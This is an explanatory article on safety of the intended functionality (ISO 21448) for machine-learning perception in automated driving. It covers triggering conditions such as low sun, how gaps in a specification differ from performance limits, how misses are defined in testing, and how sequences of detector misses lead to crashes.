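# Analysing functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in machine-learning perception

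## Background: hazards without a component fault

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of automotive safety engineering concerned with cars that behave dangerously although no component has failed. Its main text is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published by the International Organization for Standardization. Engineers who apply it look for functional insufficiencies, weaknesses in how they specified or built a driving function, and for triggering conditions, the circumstances on the road that expose those weaknesses. The field developed around driver assistance and automated driving, in which software acts on what the car senses around it. Much of that software now learns from examples, and nobody can tell from its code when it will be wrong.

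Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is driving west late on a winter afternoon, and another vehicle has stopped in its lane. The low sun behind the stopped vehicle floods the camera image with glare, and the neural network that detects vehicles misses this one, so the car does not brake. A technician later finds the camera within its tolerances, the wiring and brakes in order, and the software running as installed. The network computed exactly the output that its trained weights produce for such an image.

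### How learned perception works

A car of this kind carries cameras and often radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each sensor produces many frames of data per second. To build the perception software, developers record drives, and annotators mark each vehicle and pedestrian in the recordings with a box and a class name. Developers treat these labels as correct and call them the ground truth. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, typically many millions of numbers, until the network's output on the recordings is close to the labels, without anyone writing down what a vehicle looks like.

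On the road, the trained network receives a new frame and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines a kind of lidar detector that produces a three-dimensional box for each object it recognises in a frame. Other networks label each pixel of an image to mark out the road surface. Further software discards objects whose score falls below a threshold, links the rest from frame to frame and passes them to the planner, the program that sets speed and steering. If the stopped vehicle is missing from the list, the planner treats the lane as empty and holds speed, which is the correct output for an empty lane.

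Developers test a detector on recordings kept out of training, and the main result they report is usually an average over all of them. Suppose a test set holds 100,000 vehicles, 500 of which appear against a low sun. A network that finds 99.2% of the others but only 40% of those 500 still scores 98.9% overall. The weakness lowers the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, yet it would make the braking function nearly useless on a westbound road near sunset. Low sun is rare across all driving, but someone who commutes west can meet it every clear evening for weeks.

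Developers also cannot assume that a setting which works in one condition will work in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* addresses this with a statistical test, which selects the score threshold on recordings from one condition, applies it unchanged to recordings from another, and checks whether the detector still meets its performance target. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, where a learned system reacts unpredictably to something new, from a lack of robustness, where it treats similar inputs inconsistently. Low sun could expose a lack of generalisation if the training recordings hardly contained it, or a lack of robustness if they did contain it but a slight change in the glare still makes the detection flicker on and off.

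### From low sun to a collision

ISO (2022) describes a causal chain from circumstance to harm, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) illustrate it with a similar braking case in *STEAM & MoSAFE*.

The chain starts with the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count both the missed object and anything that makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. The triggering condition here is therefore a vehicle stopped in the lane and seen against a low sun, not the low sun alone.

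That condition activates a functional insufficiency, which ISO divides into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or, in this case, the network's poor detection rate in glare. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. The same crash can involve both. A driving function's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its developers designed it to work. If the ODD includes driving towards a setting sun and nobody wrote a detection requirement for it, the specification was insufficient before anyone trained the network. Writing such requirements for learned perception is also hard.

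An activated insufficiency in one element of the system, here the camera network, produces what ISO calls an output insufficiency. In the low-sun case, this output insufficiency is a false negative, an object that perception misses. ISO's example is a false positive, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

A single false negative rarely matters. At 20 metres per second, a car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the network normally detects a stopped vehicle at 65 metres, the car has 40 metres to spare, which it covers in two seconds, or 20 frames at ten frames per second. One missed frame uses up two metres of that margin, and slightly harder braking makes up for it. If the network misses the vehicle for more than 20 frames, the car cannot stop in time even under full braking.

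The result is hazardous behaviour, which is always behaviour of the vehicle as a whole, in this case a failure to brake. The hazard is the potential for harm that this creates, here through a rear-end collision. Whether harm follows depends on the rest of the scenario and the people in it, since the stopped vehicle may pull away or the driver may look up and brake. A level 2 system on the SAE scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. A driver who falls asleep commits what ISO calls indirect misuse, which removes the chance to correct hazardous behaviour but cannot cause it. Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, for instance when a driver switches on a highway function in town and the car runs a stop sign, so ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition.

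Harm often requires more than one insufficiency. If the car also has a radar that would have detected the stopped vehicle, the camera network's weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only when the radar does not compensate for it. ISO calls this weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, or a single-point one if the car has only the camera. A driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect a sleeping driver adds another insufficiency with its own triggering condition.

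Each of these terms is defined partly by a contribution to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. An engineer who discovers that glare halves the detection rate has therefore found only a *potential* functional insufficiency and a *potential* triggering condition until they show that the missed detections can leave the car without braking. The draft that national standards bodies voted on, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), called a performance insufficiency a "performance limitation" and defined an insufficiency of specification as one "leading to" hazardous behaviour. The published text uses "contributing to" instead, which suits cars with several sensors better because one element's error seldom causes a crash alone. The standard's figures also use *hazardous event*, the term for hazardous behaviour that occurs where it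 can do harm, without an explicit definition. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) traces how the resulting ambiguity affects the neighbouring terms.

### Where ISO 26262 stops

When this work began, carmakers already had ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard assumes that "the intended functionality is safe", as ISO states in the introduction to ISO 21448. It requires engineers to control any departure from that functionality, whether through random hardware failures or systematic faults such as programming errors, but the car in the low sun showed no such departure.

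*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies sensor problems by root cause. A photodetector's loss of sensitivity is a random hardware failure and a firmware crash is a systematic fault, so both fall mainly under ISO 26262. Airborne particles that scatter light, dirt on a radar's cover and misleading radar reflections are external conditions that expose a performance limit, so they fall under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both standards, and calibration that drifts with age may fall under either, depending on the analysis. If a camera missed a stopped vehicle because its exposure control had broken, the case would fall under ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448, although the driver would notice no difference from a miss caused by a performance limit.

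ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it covers them in a separate standard because different measures help against them. For example, repair cannot restore a detection ability that the network never had.

The division can also mislead. Under ISO 26262, a component rated QM (quality management) needs no dedicated safety measures, and safety teams have traditionally excluded such components from closer analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that these components can contribute to SOTIF hazards when the system includes AI, and that teams need to re-examine them.

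ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks, direct injuries from the technology such as eye damage from a lidar beam, or deliberate abuse. The 2021 draft's example of abuse is using a dummy hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. ISO also did not intend the standard for airbags or stability control, which engineers have well-established ways to test.

### Four areas of scenarios

In ISO 21448, a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, including what the road users do. The standard classifies the scenarios relevant to a function by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

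| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario of a stopped vehicle in low sun is in Area 3 until someone notices the problem. When a test driver or a simulation reveals it, the scenario moves to Area 2, but the car is no safer. The scenario reaches Area 1 only when the developers have changed the function and shown that the car now brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian emergency brake, describes moving scenarios from unknown to known as the purpose of exploratory testing.

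According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the scheme is distinctive because it deals explicitly with situations that are both unknown and unsafe. These are also the situations where it is hardest to use. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO provides no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur, and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. Counting scenarios would not be enough to show that the risk is low. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the argument for low risk also depends on the severity and probability of harm, so one westbound commuter road may contribute more to the risk than many rare events.

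### The work, clause by clause

ISO sells the full standard, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's nine clauses of activities, numbered 5 to 13, as do Czarnecki and Kuwajima.

Under Clause 5, the developers specify the function and design the system, including the ODD, the use cases and the rules for acceptable driving. Under Clause 6, they identify the hazardous behaviours the vehicle could show, whatever the cause and whether inside or outside the ODD. For emergency braking, these include failing to brake and braking for no reason. The developers may drop a behaviour only if every hazard it could create is either harmless or generally controllable, and driving into a stopped vehicle is neither. For each remaining behaviour, they set an acceptance criterion for judging later whether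 the remaining risk is unreasonable. In an example in an annex to the standard, needless braking must not be more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues describe the benchmark as the average distance driven between such collisions, calculated by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of collisions.

After analysing effects, the team looks for causes under Clause 7. It identifies potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, using analytical methods that have their own literature, and estimates whether the system's response to them is acceptable. Low sun ahead is one triggering condition the team should record at this step. If the response is not acceptable, the team modifies the function under Clause 8. It could add a radar, restrict the function when the camera detects glare, or have the system hand control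 back to the driver in time. The team then adds any such change to the specification and repeats the process from Clause 5.

If the response is acceptable, Clause 9 calls for a verification and validation strategy with validation targets, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, with tests of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated vehicle. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, through exploratory driving, long-term fleet tests and a largely statistical argument about what the driving and tests have not revealed. Under Clause 12, the team reviews all the evidence and recommends for or against release. Under Clause 13, the manufacturer monitors vehicles in the field and checks, among other things, whether its estimate of the residual risk at release was accurate.

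### The state of the standards

The revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 made clear that something beyond that standard was needed, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. The first result was ISO/PAS 21448, a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary form of standard. ISO (2019) intended it especially for emergency intervention systems and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added Clause 13. It also names machine learning as a technology for which failures of perception and robustness are particularly relevant.

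ISO is preparing a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. By 3 July 2026 the revision had reached stage 20.20, the start of study on a working draft, and its scope was still identical to that of the 2022 edition. The 2022 edition remains in force until ISO publishes the new one.

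For learned components, engineers read ISO 21448 together with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards and applies once a safety requirement from them has been assigned to an AI component. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a life cycle for developing these systems and their datasets, and guidance on arguing that the component is safe enough. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an analysis under ISO 21448 shows that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from its view. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in an occluded area. Under ISO/PAS 8800, this becomes a requirement that the training set contain labelled occluded areas. For the low-sun case, the equivalent would be a minimum share of labelled vehicles in front of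 a low sun.

The document covers machine learning in general and explicitly does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most perception systems use. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has dropped a plan for two successor specifications. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard in their place. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* covers general requirements. Later parts could cover specific methods.

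## Specification gaps: defining pedestrian and drivable space

A requirement is testable when two people who apply it to the same recording reach the same result. "Detect pedestrians" is not testable because it does not specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how early the network must detect them, in which conditions, or how many misses are tolerable. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides this missing information into a concept specification and a performance specification. The concept specification lists what perception must recognise, such as a pedestrian's pose, movement and activity, along with features that could affect recognition, such as clothing and occlusion. The performance specification gives the detection range, timing and permitted uncertainty for each kind of scenario.

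In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive a performance requirement for the object detector of a car that must stop if a pedestrian is using a crossing in a British town. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions. "Close" means within one metre of the crossing, and "correct" means within 50 centimetres. A tester can measure these distances, but the requirement does not define "pedestrian".

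### Who is a pedestrian

As an example, Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition settles some cases, but annotators have to decide the others.

| Case | Under this definition | Labels and training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a scooter | A rider, so not a pedestrian | Riders need their own class; if annotators leave them unlabelled, the network learns to treat an upright human figure as background | "Pedestrian" is the wrong class for a real obstacle |
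| Wheelchair user | Unclear: is a wheelchair a vehicle? | Annotators will disagree unless the rule names wheelchairs | Without a label, a miss never enters the score |
| Person in costume | A pedestrian | The label is easy, but recordings contain few examples | Testers must stage or synthesise the case |
| Half-hidden person | A pedestrian | The box can enclose the visible part or the estimated whole body | One detection can pass under one box rule and fail under the other |
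| Reflection or poster | Not a person in that place | The data need examples without a pedestrian label | A detection is a false positive |

Taken literally, the definition also excludes a person on the pavement who is about to step off, even though an emergency braking system must detect that person early. Gauerhof and colleagues avoid this gap by writing "on or close to".

Speed is a good reason to separate scooter riders from people on foot. A rider at 20 km/h covers about 5.6 metres in a second and a walker about 1.4, so a planner that treats the rider as a walker will predict a position about four metres off after one second. Leaving out wheelchair users has no such justification, but it happens easily. The requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* cover only upright poses, so SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian emergency brake, is not designed for people who sit or lie on the road. Gauerhof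 and colleagues found no people with disabilities in JAAD, the public data set of pedestrian videos they used.

### What is drivable

Annotators who label the road surface pixel by pixel must also label ambiguous areas. A puddle on a city street is drivable, but a flooded underpass is not. A car trained to avoid puddles would brake or swerve whenever it rained. In a camera image both are flat, reflective surfaces, and the image may give no indication of depth. An annotator who knows the place can label them differently, but the network then has to learn the difference from images that do not show it.

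Whether gravel is drivable depends on the road. SMIRK's ODD consists of asphalt lanes with gravel shoulders, so a sensible rule there would mark gravel as undrivable, but on a farm track gravel is the road surface. Whether a kerb is drivable also depends on speed. A car can climb one at walking pace to make room for an ambulance, but at 50 km/h the impact can burst a tyre. If annotators mark kerbs and pavements as undrivable, the planner loses an escape route, and if they mark them as drivable, it may plan a path among pedestrians.

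Much of this trouble comes from using one label for both what a surface is and what a car should do there. Annotators could record material, height steps and standing water separately and leave the decision to the planner, which has access to the car's speed and ground clearance. Testers could then check each property against a measurement. They would still have to decide which errors matter, because an average over all road pixels can hide a missed flooded dip, as a test-set average can hide missed vehicles in low sun. Czarnecki and Salay judge importance by consequence, so they treat perceiving slight roughness as relevant only to comfort and perceiving a big pothole as relevant to safety.

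### Telling the two insufficiencies apart

The standard's definitions suggest asking whether perception could have met every written requirement while the car still behaved dangerously in the same scenario. If so, the specification is insufficient. If not, the car has a performance insufficiency. In practice, an engineer collects the requirements that applied, constructs the worst output they permit, and feeds it to the planner in simulation. The engineer should include requirements derived from safety analyses, even if the company doesn't label them as part of the specification, because ISO's 2021 draft counted them as part of it.

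Suppose a carmaker adopted SMIRK's requirements for a production car, and the car hit a wheelchair user whom the network had not detected. This would be an insufficiency of specification, because the requirements cover only upright people and the missed detection would not violate them. The carmaker could exclude seated people from the ODD, but the car would have to detect the person to determine that it had left the ODD.

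Suppose a car built to the requirements of Gauerhof and colleagues fails to detect someone under an umbrella at a British crossing. The ODD includes variable weather, and the detector must identify pedestrians from 50 metres. Any output that omits this person violates the requirements, so the failure is a performance insufficiency. A likely cause is that JAAD contains no umbrellas.

In the third case, a car drives into a flooded dip because the labelling rule classed all water on the carriageway as drivable. The network followed the rule, so the specification was insufficient. The team rewrites the rule to exclude water deeper than 20 centimetres. At the next flood, the network again classes the deep water as drivable. This time it violates a requirement, so the insufficiency is one of performance. The camera cannot measure the depth of opaque water, so the team now needs another sensor or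 a more cautious rule.

The test result matters because each outcome calls for a different remedy. More recordings labelled under the old rule would only have made the network more consistent in classifying flooded road as drivable.

Requirements stated as rates need extra care. SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If wheelchair users were in scope and appeared in 1% of the test images, a network could miss every one of them and still comply, because the specification would have no separate requirement for that group.

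### When the data are the specification

One objection is that the line between specification and performance disappears when the training data act as the specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that defining a training set is the only way to fully specify perception. On that view, the umbrella case is a specification gap rather than a performance failure, because the training data contained no umbrellas and the network therefore did not violate its specification.

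The objection holds for a team whose only specification is its data. It is weaker when a written requirement sets out what the data must contain, because the data set can then be tested against that requirement with a definite result. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, require the data to include the types of pedestrian who use British crossings, and they could show that the JAAD data set does not meet this requirement.

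Some ambiguity will remain, because no written definition of "pedestrian" can settle every possible figure on a road. Czarnecki and Salay call this conceptual uncertainty and propose to measure it by how often annotators disagree. They distinguish it from gaps in the data, labelling mistakes and uncertainty about what the model has learned. If annotators who know the rule disagree about how to label a wheelchair user, the rule needs work. If they agree but the network's output differs, engineers should look at the data or the network.

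### Requirements on data

Where a full definition is impossible, engineers can write a partial one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A programmer can turn this into a fallback rule: when the network is unsure about an object, the car treats anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This rule would miss a stilt-walker, so the rule needs its own safety analysis. The car may not need the concept of a pedestrian to avoid obstacles, since it must not hit a solid object of any class. The paper also recommends that data cover the range of possible inputs in proportion to risk, with more examples where an error would do more harm.

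Gauerhof and colleagues turn such advice into 14 requirements, under which the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Two of them require each box that annotators draw to contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. If a box left out an arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit while exceeding it. If boxes were very large, free road would count as occupied.

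They then checked JAAD, whose videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, against the list. They found no pelican crossings (the British type with push-button signals), fog, sunset light or running pedestrians, and no variety of skin colour or ethnicity. In most images the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A network trained on this data had a log-average miss rate of 29% for people taller than 50 pixels. This metric averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm settings. The rate was 47% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and 62% for people in that height range who were more than three quarters hidden.

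The weak point of this specification is the word "sufficient", which appears in all five completeness requirements, in phrases such as a sufficient range of pedestrians, distances or occlusion. The specification gives its central number, 50 metres, as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h when the car loses 20 km/h each second. Braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, so the figure is right only if it includes 1.5 seconds of travel at 60 km/h before the brakes act.

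SMIRK's developers reused most of these requirements and replaced "sufficient" with ranges. Their data must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. They could be this exact because they restricted the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and generated every image in a simulator. Even so, one requirement changed between writing and testing. The specification allows the network to miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive frames in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. On the independent verification data, the network alone had more than one miss in 0.13% of sequences. The complete component adds an anomaly detector, which rejects traffic cones and other unfamiliar objects but also some real people. Its figure was 2.3%, which is within the limit in the table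 but above the one in the specification.

Later work, such as *PCICF* (2025), still treats the data set as something to qualify. Its framework classifies how pedestrians cross in front of vehicles and assesses whether a data set suits software meant for particular crossing events. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method behind SMIRK's safety case, allows a team to demand less of a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy.

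### Requirements from human performance

People recognise cars through frost and blur without being given a definition of a car. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's decisions either.

They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. Their measure, Δv, is 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established index of how much visual information survives. With a checklist of hazards in computer vision, they reduced 50 candidate transformations to eight, among them frost, defocus blur, brightness and contrast. About 2,000 online participants then saw pictures for 0.2 seconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation there were 1,000 pairs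 of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The threshold *t* is the value of Δv at which human accuracy drops significantly below its level on the originals. The requirement on the network is then:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ *t* ≥ accuracy on the original images

For frost, *t* was 0.84. A companion requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels.

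None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail without losing much accuracy. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, lost at most about half a percentage point under each of the four transformations they report for ordinary photographs. The test also fails a network unless there is strong evidence that it meets the requirements, so one whose true accuracy did not change at all would fail 95 times in 100. The losses were larger on a set of very small images, where one network lost eight points under changes of contrast.

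The method replaces a vague requirement such as "robust to frost" with a numerical threshold, but it covers only part of the problem. The experiment covered cars in single images, and the thresholds do not carry over to other kinds of image. On the small images, for example, the frost threshold fell to 0.61. The transformations alter the whole picture, so they cannot settle whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian. Human perception is also a doubtful standard in conditions where people crash, such as low sun. A team could use human tolerance as a minimum and set stricter requirements where the hazard analysis calls for them.

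### What counts as a miss

Even with good labels, a test needs a rule for deciding whether the network's output counts as a hit or a miss, which engineers call a test oracle. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices involved in defining one. These choices can greatly change the measured miss rate. For example, say ten people are labelled in a frame and the network correctly detects six. Of the other four, two stand behind a bus, one is 60 metres away, and one rides a scooter that the network reports as a bicycle. If every label counts, the miss rate is 40%. Leaving out hidden people makes it two in eight, or 25%. Adding a cut-off at 50 metres makes it one in seven, and also accepting a wrong class reduces it to zero.

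Each of these rules can be defended. The planner may already be designed to allow for someone behind the bus, so perception need not detect them. But Hoss notes that a tracker could retain a cyclist detected before a truck hid them, and that some radar beams pass underneath a truck. Excluding areas from testing as irrelevant carries a similar risk, because a pedestrian far from the road may be running towards it.

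Matching rules can also turn a useful detection into an error. The tracking challenge of nuScenes, a public driving data set, matches a detection to a labelled object only if the centres of their boxes are within two metres of each other and their classes agree. If a network detects only the rear three metres of a 12-metre truck, the centres are 4.5 metres apart. The rule then produces a false negative and a false positive, although the network has located the part of the truck that the car could hit. The challenge also ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on the class, so a good score is little evidence that a network meets a requirement that begins at 50 metres.

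SMIRK's oracle instead accepts a detection if the area shared by the labelled and predicted boxes is at least half the total area they cover together. A box that fits worse is a false positive, and a false negative occurs only when the network draws no box. Under Hoss's definitions, a badly fitting box would count as both errors, so SMIRK's miss rates are not comparable with those from an oracle that uses them. In one of SMIRK's examples, the labelled box is much too large, probably because a single pixel of the person shows below the visible arm. The network's tighter box counts as a false positive, even though braking for that person would be right. The developers found that newcomers struggled to understand that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and they recommend internal training on the metrics. They define "occluded" pedestrians as people whose box touches the edge of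 the image, so the results for that group do not measure how well the network detects people partly hidden by objects such as vans.

Testers must decide whether a brief gap in detection counts as a miss. The nuScenes challenge counts every missed frame, while another oracle might ignore a single gap too short to affect driving. Testers must also decide whether a late but correct detection is a miss.

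Hoss concludes that nobody can define hits and misses completely objectively, because labelling always involves judgement, and that such statistics can support a safety argument only if the oracle is clearly defined. Feifel (2025), in a dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection, likewise makes safety depend on a structured argument with verifiable evidence. A miss rate without its matching rules cannot provide this. Even with a complete set of rules, a network that misses nobody can report a pedestrian's position or speed wrongly, and a planner that works perfectly from that report can still hit the pedestrian.

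## From a perception error to a hazardous manoeuvre

Two detectors can both miss a stopped vehicle in 10% of frames and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If a detector misses the vehicle in random frames, the car brakes almost normally, but if it misses the vehicle in every frame of one approach out of ten, the car crashes on that approach. The miss rate is the same in both cases because it does not measure how the misses are distributed over time.

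### How many frames the car can lose

Suppose the car facing the low sun is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 16 metres to stop. If the stopped vehicle becomes detectable at 40 metres and the system takes 0.5 seconds from detection to full braking, the detector can miss the vehicle for:

(40 m − 16 m) / 13.9 m/s − 0.5 s ≈ 1.2 s

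At ten frames per second, the margin is 12 missed frames. A thirteenth miss leads to a collision at about 13 km/h, and 20 misses lead to one at about 41 km/h. The margin shrinks to 6 frames on a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, and to 5 frames at 60 km/h on a dry road.

If the detector has a 10% chance of missing the vehicle in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of 13 misses in a row is 0.1¹³, or one in ten trillion. But the sun stays in the same place throughout an approach, so glare affects all the frames together. The network in the earlier example found only 40% of vehicles against a low sun. If its misses were independent within the glare, 13 in a row would occur in 0.13% of approaches. If glare instead hid the vehicle for whole approaches, such a run would occur in 60% of them. Both cases produce the same score on a test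 set of single frames, so testers have to score recordings as sequences.

### Errors as sequences

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add this timing to the standard's causal chain in STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. They replace the single error with an error sequence, which records the time steps at which errors occur. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences by the size and timing of their errors, for example those in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a given total time during an approach. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, for example braking that lapses for longer than a set limit. Errors can pass from perception to the module that predicts what other road users will do, and then to planning, before they affect the vehicle's behaviour.

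STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two properties. The table applies this to a driverless car in the low-sun case.

| | Affects whether failing to brake causes harm | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the sensor input** | A stopped vehicle in the lane | Low sun, the vehicle's colour |
| **Does not affect the sensor input** | Road friction | The music playing in the stopped vehicle |

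Triggering conditions always come from the top row. A team needs only the left column to judge how severe a behaviour would be, so it can do that work under Clause 6 before anyone has chosen a detector. To search for causes under Clause 7, the team also needs the top right cell. If a human is supposed to take over, low sun belongs in the top left cell, because it dazzles the driver as well as the camera.

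### Working back from the crash

The accompanying method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), starts with a simple model of the car's motion and its driving policy. In the worked example, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, to stop 5 metres behind it after 15 seconds. The policy continuously recalculates the required braking from speed and distance, so it corrects many errors. Even if the car always braked at half the required level, it would overshoot by less than 2 metres.

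Czarnecki and Kuwajima then interrupt the braking. During an interruption the car accelerates as if the road were clear, and afterwards it can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. They calculate the worst outcome for each total length of interruption and rate it using the ISO 26262 severity classes.

| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
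| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0, no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1, light to moderate injuries |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2, severe injuries, survival probable |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3, survival uncertain |

Over 150 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the car cannot crash if braking lapses in fewer than 19 steps. The timing of the lapses matters as well as their total length. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, and so did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

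The next step is to work backwards through the software. The planner brakes only for a vehicle that the tracker reports, so it does not brake in any step without a tracked vehicle. The tracker links detections over time and drops a vehicle only after several misses in a row. It can compensate for missed detections but never adds misses of its own, so 19 steps without a tracked vehicle require at least 19 missed detections. Nineteen missed detections do not always produce 19 such steps, because the tracker might compensate for all of them if they were scattered. The resulting pattern therefore includes every dangerous sequence of misses and many harmless ones, which makes it a cautious basis for a safety limit.

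Backward reasoning can't continue past the neural network, because nobody can derive which images will cause a miss. Testers instead measure how often the pattern occurs in each kind of condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that a team can therefore assure safety without proving which conditions cause the misses, although knowing the cause helps to fix them. This works only if the team measures the conditions that matter, such as low sun, separately.

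To check the method, they calibrated the model to a real driving system with a lidar detector and ran that system in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe, plus 9 that the tracker would absorb, for a total of 16. They then removed between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment, running each number 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 misses, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can when missed detections interrupt braking, and the simulated car did not. Because the collision rate rose from 0% to 100% with only four more consecutive misses, an average miss rate would have revealed little about this system.

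The method needs modules with readable interfaces, such as a list of objects. In a driving system that consists mostly of neural networks, the modules exchange internal numbers that nobody can check against a specification, so the derivation has no starting point.

### From a crash limit to a miss limit

A manufacturer sets its acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, for example as a maximum crash rate, while the team that trains the detector needs a limit on misses. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two with a template for a safety argument. It divides the permitted crash rate among hazardous situations, with a reserve for those the analysis overlooked. For each situation, the crash rate is a product:

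crash rate = P(situation) × P(error pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and pattern)

The middle term depends on the detector. The template splits it by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion, such as rain or crowding, and weights each by how often it occurs. A final formula links the pattern in each condition to the miss rate for single frames. A team can work down through the calculation to set limits, or up through it to estimate risk from test results.

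In the case study, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car's maximum braking was 2.86 m/s², so a lapse of 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames, could cause a crash. The tracker absorbs 9 more misses, so the hazardous pattern is at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of an approach.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
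| Upper bound with 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of approaches but account for almost 90% of the estimated risk, even though the detector did not perform worse in them. The estimate is high because there are only 67 frames of these scenes, so the confidence margin more than doubles the miss rate, and the chance of 14 misses rises very steeply with that rate. At the measured rate of 4.5%, that chance would be about 20,000 times smaller. The most useful next step would be to record more crowded scenes before deciding whether the detector needs work there.

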